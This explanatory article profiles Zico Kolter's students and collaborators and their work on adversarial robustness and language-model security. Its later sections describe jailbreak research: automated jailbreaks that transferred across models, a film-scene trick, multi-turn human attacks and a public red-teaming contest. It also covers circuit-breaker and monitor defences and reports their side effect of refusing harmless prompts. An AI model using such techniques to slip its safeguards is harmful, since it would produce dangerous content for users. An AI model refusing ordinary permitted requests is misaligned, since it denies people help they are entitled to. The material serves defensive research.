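# Zico Kolter's Students and Collaborators in AI Robustness and Safety

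## Who are Zico Kolter's students and collaborators?

Zico Kolter is a computer scientist who heads the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples. Kolter works mainly on optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice among many, and on robustness, a trained model's ability to keep giving right answers when somebody tampers with its input. He finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2010, spent two years at MIT and joined CMU in August 2012. He was an assistant professor until 2018 and an associate professor until June 2024, and became professor and department head the next month, according to Qualcomm (2025), the chip maker whose board he joined in September 2025. He also chairs the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

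OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board and its Safety and Security Committee in August 2024. The committee's job was to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions for all OpenAI projects, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*. OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, and the committee belongs to the Foundation's board, with authority over safety and security practices in both. Kolter still chaired the committee in September 2026, when the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. Kolter has also been chief data scientist at the software company C3.ai and chief expert at the engineering firm Bosch, a title he still listed in January 2026.

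### The basic concepts

Much of the work that Kolter's students did with him starts from the fact that a small, deliberate change to an input can cause a trained model to make a large mistake. An input altered to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial example. For instance, someone could add a faint grey smudge to a photographed cheque so that a banking app reads a 1 in the amount as a 7, even though a clerk would still see a 1.

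Before researchers can measure a defence, they have to define the perturbation set, which is all the changes an attacker is allowed to make. For the cheque, it might contain every change that makes no pixel more than 3 per cent lighter or darker. Any later claim of safety holds only for that set. A crease changes a few pixels by a lot, so it falls outside the set, and an app that withstands every permitted change may still misread a creased cheque.

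Defending a model is harder than attacking it. Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer on an image $x$, $y$ for the right answer and $\Delta$ for the perturbation set. The attacker needs only one alteration $\delta$ in $\Delta$ for which $f(x+\delta) \neq y$, while the defender needs $f(x+\delta) = y$ for every $\delta$ in $\Delta$. The defender can't test them all by trial and error. A 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and if each pixel can become one shade lighter, become one shade darker or stay the same, there are $3^{784}$ versions of the image, which is more than $10^{374}$. A defender who has checked a billion of these knows little about the rest. The attacker doesn't have to search blindly, because anyone with a copy of the model can calculate which pixels affect its answer most and change those.

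Adversarial training is the practical response. At each step of training, engineers look for the smudge that does the most damage and then adjust the model so that it reads the smudged cheque correctly. In symbols, they choose the model's internal settings $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big),$$

where $L$ measures how wrong an answer is and the sum runs over the training examples. The maximum is the attacker's search, and the minimum is ordinary training. The weak point is the search. In practice it finds a bad smudge and can miss the worst one, so a model may hold up against the attack its makers ran and fall to a better one.

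A certified defence removes that doubt for a stated set of perturbations, because it comes with a proof that no alteration in the set changes the model's answer. For one particular cheque, the bank would know that no smudge within the 3 per cent limit can change what the app reads. That reading could still be wrong. If the app misreads the clean cheque, it will make the same mistake under every smudge within the limit.

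Language models, the programs behind chatbots, brought a second set of terms. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, such as "stove" after "she put the kettle on the". Developers later train the model to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes it produce what it was trained to refuse. A chatbot might decline to explain how to break into a neighbour's house, then explain it when the user asks for a scene in a burglary film. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work, so if 20 of 100 such requests produce the instructions, the rate is 20 per cent. Red teaming means testing a system by having people or programs try to make it misbehave.

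Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Suppose a hospital's letters about a patient were accidentally included in the training text, and the patient wants them removed. The developer could train a new model without the letters, but that would be very expensive. Unlearning is meant to produce the same behaviour by altering the existing model.

The imbalance between attacker and defender is, if anything, worse with text, because a user can type anything and there is no natural counterpart to the 3 per cent limit. A low attack success rate can also make a defence look stronger than it is. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. A company that runs a chatbot can cut off a user after a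 run of suspicious requests, but it can't do this to someone who has downloaded the model and runs it at home.

### The students and postdocs

Nine younger researchers worked on these problems, or on the optimization methods close to them, with Kolter.

| Name | Role with Kolter | Years | Co-adviser | Main subject with Kolter | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Wong | PhD student | 2015–2020 | None known | Certified defences, adversarial training | Assistant professor, University of Pennsylvania, since 2022 |
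| Jeremy Cohen | PhD student | Finished by August 2024 | Ameet Talwalkar | Certified defences, behaviour of training algorithms | Research fellow, Flatiron Institute (December 2025) |
| Leslie Rice | Co-author; supervision unconfirmed | Joint papers 2020–2023 | Unknown | Adversarial training, certified defences | Unknown |
| Brandon Amos | PhD student | 2014–2019, with Kolter from 2016 | None known | Optimization inside neural networks | Technical staff, Reflection AI, since 2025 |
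| Pratyush Maini | PhD student | By 2023 to at least April 2026 | Zachary Lipton | Memorization, unlearning, training data | PhD candidate; founding member of DatologyAI (April 2026) |
| Andy Zou | PhD student | By 2023 to at least April 2025 | Matt Fredrikson | Attacks on language models and defences against them | PhD student; co-founder and chief technology officer of Gray Swan AI (April 2025) |
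| Dylan Sam | PhD student | Dates unknown | None known | Safe language models, training data | Fourth-year PhD student; student researcher at Google Research (undated) |
| Avi Schwarzschild | Postdoc | From August 2023 | None known | Memorization, unlearning | Postdoc at CMU (April 2024) |
| Alex Robey | Postdoc | September 2024–May 2026 | None known | Jailbreaks, safety in pretraining | Postdoc at CMU until May 2026; next post unknown |

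Wong has known Kolter longest. They began doing research together in 2012, the year Kolter arrived at Carnegie Mellon and three years before Wong started his doctorate. They first worked on molecular energy optimization, according to *Eric Wong*, a profile by the Siebel Scholars scholarship programme, and published a paper on it in 2015. During those years Wong also worked on software vulnerabilities at CERT, a computer security organisation. His doctoral work on provable defences combined security and optimization. Kolter chaired the committee for his thesis, *Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks* (2020), and the other members were Barnabás Póczos, Matt Fredrikson and Aleksander Mądry of MIT. Wong then spent two years as a postdoc with Mądry before the University of Pennsylvania hired him.

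Cohen worked on certified defences in 2019 but has since moved from robustness to the more basic question of why the algorithms that train neural networks behave as they do. He has continued this work at the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, which he joined in August 2024, according to the Simons Foundation's *Jeremy Cohen, Ph.D*.

Amos gives 2014 as the start of his doctorate, but he spent the first two years working on mobile systems with another CMU professor, Mahadev Satyanarayanan, and joined Kolter in 2016. He and Kolter published six papers together between 2017 and 2019, all on optimization. Later, as a research scientist at Meta, he co-wrote two papers on generating jailbreaks, neither of them with Kolter. He left Meta in 2025 for the AI company Reflection AI, where he works on post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Kolter certainly supervised Amos, but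 it would be a stretch to credit Kolter with the jailbreak work.

ML Anthology's bibliography *Rice, Leslie* lists at least five papers with Kolter, published from 2020 to 2023, and Wong co-authored the 2020 paper. These papers show that Rice and Kolter worked together, but not whether Kolter supervised Rice. Rice's career after 2023 is also unclear.

The other five are from the language model era. Kolter and Lipton jointly advise Maini, who still described himself as a PhD candidate in April 2026 while also working at DatologyAI, a company that works on training data. It is uncertain whether he has graduated since. An OpenAI award funds part of his research.

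Zou's current position is less clear. He took his bachelor's and master's degrees at Berkeley under Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, according to MATS's *Andy Zou*, a profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, and then came to CMU. The author's note in AI Frontiers' *Andy Zou*, which accompanies an April 2025 article, lists him as both a doctoral student and chief technology officer of Gray Swan AI, a security company he founded with Kolter and Fredrikson. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* showed a leadership team of four that did not include Zou. This is weak evidence that he left, since companies often show only some of their staff on such a page.

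Sam studied at Brown University before CMU and, like Wong, interned at Bosch. The two postdocs arrived with doctorates from other groups, so it is harder to say how much of their approach they owe to Kolter. Schwarzschild earned his doctorate at the University of Maryland in May 2023 under Tom Goldstein, and had already published on data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in a model's training data. By April 2024 he had two papers with Maini, Lipton and Kolter, one on unlearning and one on what language models memorize.

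Before coming to Pittsburgh as Kolter's postdoc, Robey earned his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania under Hamed Hassani and George Pappas. While there, he wrote papers on jailbreaks with Wong, Kolter's former student, who was by then a professor at the university. In his CV, Robey lists both the postdoc and consulting work at Gray Swan as running from September 2024 to May 2026.

### Fredrikson, Lipton and Hendrycks

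Three more people recur in this work, and none of them was Kolter's student. Matt Fredrikson is Gray Swan's chief executive. He is also an associate professor at CMU, according to *Gray Swan AI*, a company profile on the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle. Kolter was the company's chief technical adviser in January 2026 and its chief scientist by November. Fredrikson served on Wong's thesis committee in 2020, so he knew the group's work on robustness well before the company existed, though examining a thesis involves much less collaboration than doing research together. He and Kolter were co-authors by July 2023, when they, Zou and others published an automated method for jailbreaking language models.

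Zachary Lipton, also a CMU professor, had published with Kolter by 2021. Their paper with Saurabh Garg and Sivaraman Balakrishnan was on using unlabelled data to guarantee how well a model will do on new examples. Their shared student, Maini, joined them soon after. Maini lists a 2023 paper with both advisers on whether a network stores memories in particular neurons or layers, and a 2024 paper on unlearning.

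By 2025 these separate lines of research had come together in a paper on making pretraining itself safer, which Robey lists among his publications. Maini, Sam, Zou and Robey worked on it with Fredrikson, Lipton and Kolter.

Dan Hendrycks works outside the university, at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and was still writing for its newsletter in August 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). By October 2023, he and Kolter had co-authored a paper with Zou and Fredrikson on reading and steering the internal states of language models. Zou is the most likely link between Hendrycks and Kolter, because Hendrycks had also studied at Berkeley under Song and Steinhardt. Unless an earlier joint paper exists, the collaboration was about three years old in late 2026, which is too short to call "long-running". That term fits Kolter's work with Lipton somewhat better, and his work with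 Wong best.

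## What methods did Kolter's students develop before language models?

The earliest method put an optimization problem inside a neural network. A network is a stack of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, usually by multiplying, adding and setting negative results to zero. Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, built a layer that solves a small optimization problem and passes on the solution. It finds the list of numbers $z$ that solves

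$$\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2} z^\top Q z + q^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az = b,\;\; Gz \le h.$$

Here $Q$ and $q$ determine the score of each candidate, $A$ and $b$ define equations that $z$ must satisfy exactly, and $G$ and $h$ define limits that it must not exceed. Any of these can depend on the previous layer, and training can adjust them like any other setting, so the network can learn strict rules from examples.

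Training requires knowing how the solution would change if any coefficient changed slightly. No formula gives the solution directly, so Amos and Kolter worked from the equations that hold at the best $z$, which mathematicians call the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions:

$$Qz + q + A^\top \nu + G^\top \lambda = 0, \qquad Az = b, \qquad \lambda_i (Gz - h)_i = 0 \text{ for each } i.$$

The multipliers $\nu$ and $\lambda$ measure how much the objective would change if each constraint shifted slightly. Differentiating these equations gives a linear system whose solution gives the gradients needed for training. The solver has already done most of the computation for nearly the same system while finding $z$, so getting the gradients takes almost no extra computation.

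The main demonstration of OptNet was Sudoku on a 4 by 4 grid. Amos and Kolter trained networks on 9,000 puzzles and their solutions, without giving them the rules. A conventional ten-layer network fitted the training puzzles but did poorly on 1,000 new ones. The OptNet network learned most of the rules within three passes through the data and did much better on the new puzzles. A program that has the rules can solve Sudoku easily, so the result mattered as evidence that a network could infer hard constraints from examples. However, the computation required grows with the cube of the number of variables, and Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at about 1,000 variables.

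### Proofs from a convex region

Wong, whom Amos and Kolter thanked for comments on OptNet, applied related mathematics to security. For a given image and set of permitted perturbations, an attacker can make a network produce only a certain set of outputs. If all of them favour the right class, no permitted attack can succeed. But this set has an irregular shape, and searching it exactly is impractical for all but small networks. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, enclosed it in a larger convex region, one without dents or holes, where finding the worst point is much easier. If that point is safe, so is everything in the original set. This method can raise false alarms, because the worst point may be an output that no real image could produce.

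The irregularity comes from the units that turn negative numbers into zero. Suppose the permitted changes to an image can move the input of one such unit anywhere between −1 and 2. The graph of the unit's output is a bent line that stays at zero for negative inputs and then rises to 2. Wong and Kolter replaced this line with the triangle whose corners are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The triangle contains every point on the bent line, plus others the unit can't produce. Because its edges are straight, finding the worst case becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem.

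Solving a linear program for every image and every wrong class would still take far too long. But every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, and any valid solution to the dual, even one that isn't optimal, gives a guaranteed bound on the original problem. Wong and Kolter found a formula for a good dual solution. Once the range of each unit's input is known, computing the bound takes one backward pass through a network almost identical to the one used in ordinary training. They could therefore train the classifier to improve the bound.

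They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a kind of cap called an $\ell_\infty$ limit. The trained network misclassified 1.80 per cent of unaltered digits, and the proof guaranteed that no permitted attack could raise this above 5.82 per cent. The strongest attack they ran raised it to 4.11 per cent, so the bound was fairly close to the true worst case. The same attack made an ordinary network misclassify 81.68 per cent.

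Training with this method took about five hours and used 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Wong and Kolter therefore considered it infeasible in that form for a dataset as large as ImageNet, a standard collection of full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, got around this obstacle by not analysing the network's interior at all. Their method works with any classifier $f$:

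1. Make many copies of the image $x$ and add random noise to every pixel value of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Run the copies through $f$ and count the answers.
3. Return the most common answer. This vote defines a new, "smoothed" classifier $g$.
4. Use the counts to estimate how probable the most common answer is, and convert that probability into a distance within which $g$'s answer can't change.

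The vote is stable because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so if $f$ answers "cat" almost everywhere in one, it must answer "cat" in most of the other. The guaranteed distance is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

$R$ is an $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. $p_A$ is the probability that $f$ gives its most common answer on a noisy copy, or a lower bound on that probability. $p_B$ is the probability of the second most common answer, or an upper bound on it. $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability back to the matching $t$.

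If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.326$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) \approx -2.326$, so $R \approx 0.25 \times 4.652 \approx 1.16$. An attacker could then shift 100 pixel values by about 29 of the 255 brightness levels each, and $g$ would still give the same answer. If the vote were closer, with $p_A = 0.6$ and $p_B = 0.4$, the radius would shrink to about 0.13.

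Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed smoothing as a provable defence, under the name PixelDP, and had used it to train the first certified ImageNet classifier. Li and colleagues then proved a stronger guarantee, but both guarantees gave a smaller radius than the smoothed classifier really had. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier, of all those consistent with the observed probabilities, would be easiest to fool. With two classes, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. The formula for $R$ gives exactly the distance at which its vote flips, so nobody can prove a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

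On ImageNet, their classifier was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 49 per cent of test images. It was correct on 67 per cent when no guarantee was required. At a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12 per cent. Certifying one image took 110 seconds because it used 100,000 noisy copies. Each certificate had up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong because $p_A$ is only an estimate.

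The guarantee also carries over poorly to perturbation sets of other shapes. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 pixel values. Changing every value by one brightness level gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.52, which is outside the radius of 1.16 in the example. No human would notice the change. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other sets. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalised the argument beyond bell-curve noise and applied it to an attacker who falsifies labels in the training data. SmoothLLM, a later defence for chatbots, also takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the input.

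Smoothing needs a classifier that works on noisy images, which Cohen and colleagues had to train specially. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, including Rice and Kolter, removed that step in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). They passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and gave the cleaned copy to an ordinary classifier. Both models were publicly available and needed no further training. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 rose to 71 per cent, 14 points above the previous best.

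Carlini and colleagues say the method needed no new technical ideas, so most of the improvement came from better image models. It was also weaker against large changes. At a radius of 3, it certified 13 per cent, less than most of the earlier smoothing methods they listed.

### Faster adversarial training and its failures

Most practitioners preferred adversarial training to certificates because it resisted known attacks better and worked on large networks. The standard version uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to look for a damaging change to the input. PGD takes several small steps, each in the direction that raises the error most, and moves back into the perturbation set after any step that leaves it. Training with ten PGD steps takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training.

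Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained models against an attack that takes a single large step from a random starting point. The one-step attack was old, and researchers had dismissed it as too weak to train against. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their model reached 45 per cent robust accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under attack) after 6 minutes of training. The attacks could change brightness by up to 8 of 255 levels. Earlier reported training times were about 80 hours for PGD and 10 hours for a shortcut called "free" adversarial training. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 2 levels, the new method reached 43 per cent robust accuracy in 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for the "free" method.

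These comparisons make the one-step attack look more important than it was. Wong and colleagues also used engineering tricks from a contest in fast training, such as lower-precision arithmetic. With the same tricks, PGD training reached 45 per cent in about 17 minutes. The one-step attack therefore made training nearly three times faster, and the rest of the speedup came from the tricks.

Wong and colleagues also noticed that one-step training sometimes collapsed, with robust accuracy dropping abruptly to zero, and named this catastrophic overfitting. They thought the random start prevented it by exposing the model to more varied changes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) showed that the random start only raised the size of change at which training collapsed. With the recommended settings, the method worked for changes of up to 9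 brightness levels, but at 10 the robust accuracy was 0 per cent.

In one run without the random start, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero at around the 23rd pass through the data, while accuracy against the one-step attack jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. The model had learned to resist the attack used in its training but nothing stronger. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got almost the same robustness by dropping the random start and taking a slightly shorter step, so randomness was not what had helped. The fast method was useful within a narrow range, but its inventors had misunderstood why it worked.

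Robust accuracy on new images also declines during full-strength adversarial training, but more slowly. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on new images as training continues, or at least don't get worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that robust accuracy on new images peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, even as it keeps rising on the training images. They found this effect, which they called robust overfitting, on four datasets. The table gives robust accuracy at the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) and at the end.

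| Dataset | Largest change per pixel value | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

This suggested that much of other researchers' recent progress came from stopping training at a good moment. TRADES, a 2019 method that many regarded as a substantial advance, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. When Rice and colleagues ran it to the end, its robust accuracy was 49.4 per cent. Plain PGD training, stopped early and tested on the same network design with the same attack, reached 57.7 per cent. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent improvements, though they compared it most closely with TRADES.

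Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score is a form of cheating, so they also tried choosing it with 1,000 images held back from training, and the result was only 0.2 points worse. Of the other remedies they tried, only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, gave a clear further gain. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still treats robust overfitting as an established effect.

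Each of these defences assumed one kind of perturbation set. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained a model against three at once, which limit the largest single change ($\ell_\infty$), the overall distance ($\ell_2$) and the sum of all changes ($\ell_1$). At each step of the attacker's search, their algorithm tries a move suited to each limit and keeps the one that most increases the model's loss. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model classified 47.0 per cent of images correctly when the attacker could choose freely among the three, compared with 40.6 per cent for the best simpler way of combining them and 15.6 per cent for a model trained only against the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Against $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone, its accuracy was 48.0 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent for the model trained only against that limit.

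### Robustness scores in 2025 and 2026

The scores from 2020 are now well below the best recent results. RobustBench, the usual public ranking, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses the fast-training model as its baseline and reports a score of 43.21 per cent on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels, compared with 70.69 per cent for a 2023 model. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives the best result as 74 per cent, from a model by Bartoldson and colleagues that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists in first place.

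Much of that gain came from data and computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million generated images and used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many. This may be why the ranking has slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in this category, and the newest dates from 2024.

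Many current certified defences limit by design how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, which gives a guarantee without thousands of noisy copies of the input. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with billions of adjustable settings. It reports better certified accuracy than earlier methods on every measure except CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), where a 2022 method's 49.0 per cent is still higher. Generated images also help, but *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that each doubling of the training set adds only about five points.

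The difference between 74% and 49% understates how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof, because the two figures refer to different perturbation sets. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74, four times the certified radius. After nearly a decade of work, the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack.

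### Cohen's work on how training proceeds

After working on robustness, Cohen first studied gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm. It repeatedly moves a network's settings a short way in the direction that lowers the error fastest, and the step size $\eta$ controls how far. Sharpness is the curvature of the error in its most curved direction (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian matrix).

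For a bowl-shaped error $\tfrac{1}{2} s w^2$, where $w$ is the setting and $s$ the sharpness, each step with step size $\eta$ replaces $w$ with $(1 - \eta s)w$. This approaches the bottom of the bowl only if $s < 2/\eta$. Above that limit, every step overshoots by more than the one before. With $\eta = 0.01$ the limit is 200, and by textbook reasoning, the sharpness should stay below it.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), which Cohen wrote with Kolter, Talwalkar and others, reports that sharpness in real networks rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then stays near that value. The error fluctuates from step to step but falls over longer stretches. Reducing the step size partway through training, which raises the limit, made sharpness immediately climb again until it neared the new limit.

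*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), also co-written by Cohen and Kolter, replaces the jagged path of training with a smooth curve, called the central flow, that follows the path's average over time. In experiments, these curves accurately predicted where training would go over long stretches. They take so much computation that they are feasible only for small networks and datasets, and they become less accurate as the step size grows.

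Other groups soon studied the subject. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues built a simple function that behaves the same way and analysed mathematically why its final sharpness is just below $2/\eta$. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites at least eight other papers with "edge of stability" in their titles, the latest from 2026.

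## How did the group shape the security of language models?

Until 2023, Kolter's group had worked mostly on image classifiers. In July of that year, Zou, Zifan Wang, Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr, Kolter and Fredrikson showed that chatbots had a similar weakness. A program could find jailbreaks for safety-trained language models. Many of these jailbreaks also worked on models the program had never accessed, so a company couldn't protect its model just by keeping the internals secret. The team got ChatGPT to produce insults and bomb recipes, according to The Bradford Era's *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024).

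Gray Swan, the company that three of the six later co-founded, calls this the first fully automated method for jailbreaking language models, which is true only in a narrow sense. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to find prompts that made another misbehave. The 2023 study also built on AutoPrompt, a 2020 method by Taylor Shin and colleagues for generating prompts automatically. A month before the study came out, Carlini, Nasr and others reported that existing automated attacks on text were too weak to break safety-trained models reliably. The new attack could do so, and it carried over to other models.

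The study changed how researchers test models. Until then, most jailbreaks were handwritten tricks that people shared online and developers patched one at a time. Afterwards, researchers were expected to show that a new defence held up against automated attacks as well. HarmBench, which Zou and Hendrycks co-wrote in February 2024, combined many attacks into one standard test. Industry has since taken up the idea. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how much worse a system behaves under attack.

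### Representation engineering

Zou next studied representations, the lists of numbers that a language model's layers produce as it processes text. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) searched these lists for directions that track concepts such as honesty. Hendrycks was the last author, and Fredrikson and Kolter were co-authors. Eleven of the 21 authors listed Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety as an affiliation and three listed CMU, so this was at least as much the center's project as Kolter's.

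Their basic method has three steps:

1. Give the model pairs of inputs that differ mainly in the concept, such as the same exchange with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to lie.
2. Record the model's representation of each input and subtract one from the other.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these differences vary most (their first principal component).

The score of a new text $x$ is $R(x)^\top v$, where $R(x)$ is its representation. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough to find a useful direction.

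Zou and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. Three sizes of the Llama 2 chat model averaged 32.3 per cent under standard scoring, which takes the answer the model gives the highest probability. Choosing the answer with the highest score along the "truth" direction raised the average to about 60 per cent. They concluded that the models often encoded the right answer but gave another, and called this dishonesty. But asking the models to rate how true each answer was raised the average to 47.2 per cent, so about half of the gain came from changing the question. A low standard score is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty.

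A direction that tracks honesty might still have no effect on what the model does. To find out, Zou and colleagues changed the representation while the model was running. They could strengthen or weaken a concept by adding or subtracting $v$, or remove it with

$$R' = R - \frac{R^\top v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

Steering models towards honesty raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, which is better evidence that the direction matters. Turner and colleagues had already used a similar method, steering models by adding vectors to their internal activity, and Zou and colleagues cite this work. There was later enough research for a survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), which uses the same division into reading and control.

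### Circuit breakers

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but once a jailbreak gets past the refusal, little prevents the model from writing the rest of the harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the internal states that produce such answers, regardless of the prompt. Fredrikson, Kolter and Hendrycks were again co-authors.

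The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and proper refusals. Write $r$ for the original model's representation and $r'$ for that of the model in training. For a harmful text $x_s$ and a harmless text $x_r$, the two loss terms are

$$L_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(r(x_s),\, r'(x_s))\big), \qquad L_r = \lVert r(x_r) - r'(x_r) \rVert_2.$$

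The first term falls to zero when the new representation of harmful text is at right angles to the old one. At that point the model should have lost its train of thought, and its answer should become incoherent. The second term penalises any change in how the model represents harmless text. At step $t$ of $T$, training minimises

$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right) L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_r,$$

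where $\alpha$ is a constant. Nearly all the weight is on disrupting harmful states at first, and the two terms count equally by the end.

Zou and colleagues applied this to two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They tested each with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which they had used in training. The table gives the average success rate over all ten conditions. MT-Bench is a test of conversational ability scored out of 10. Cygnet is a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations.

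| Model | Average attack success rate | MT-Bench score | Harmless chats refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 7.60 | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.1% | 8.05 | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 | 6.2% |
| Cygnet | 0.8% | 8.21 | Not given |

They also tested a Mistral model that other researchers had adversarially trained against the 2023 attack. That attack succeeded 7.8 per cent of the time against this model and 11.2 per cent of the time against the circuit-breaker model. But a different automated attack succeeded 68.7 per cent of the time against the adversarially trained model and only 17.5 per cent of the time against the one with circuit breakers. Adversarially trained image models had also been vulnerable to attacks not used in their training.

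Circuit breakers also helped a model that takes both images and text. They cut its compliance with harmful instructions by 84 per cent when attackers altered the images. They didn't solve the older problem of image classifiers, because a wrong label such as "cat" isn't harmful in itself, so the method has nothing to disrupt.

Zou and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which worked nearly as well as circuit breakers. They trained a small classifier to monitor the model's representations and stop any answer that looked harmful. Across five of the test conditions, the classifier reduced the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B from 32.6 to 6.8 per cent, while circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1 per cent. The attackers didn't know about the classifier, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

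Scores on standard tests fell by less than 1 per cent, but the increase in refusals may be a bigger drawback. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an outside check soon after the release, found that refusals rose from 4 to 38.5 per cent on a larger set of harmless prompts that sound risky. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, though a nurse asking about overdoses might see many.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) found that human experts who could converse over several turns broke four defences markedly more often than automated attacks did. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) lists circuit breakers and Cygnet among the four. The 2024 circuit-breaker paper had limited its claims to single-turn conversations.

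Zou later reported a more favourable result in AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* In late 2024, Gray Swan let the public attack 25 anonymised models, and contestants fully jailbroke 23 of them. The other two were Gray Swan prototypes that used circuit breakers along with other defences. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the circuit breakers contributed, and Gray Swan ran the contest that tested its own products.

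### Wong's group at Penn

Wong, Kolter's former student, took a different approach at the University of Pennsylvania. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) based *SmoothLLM* on the observation that automatically generated jailbreaks often stop working if a few characters change. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and gives every copy to the model. It then checks whether most of the responses are refusals and returns one that agrees with the majority. The model can usually still answer an ordinary question that has a few typos.

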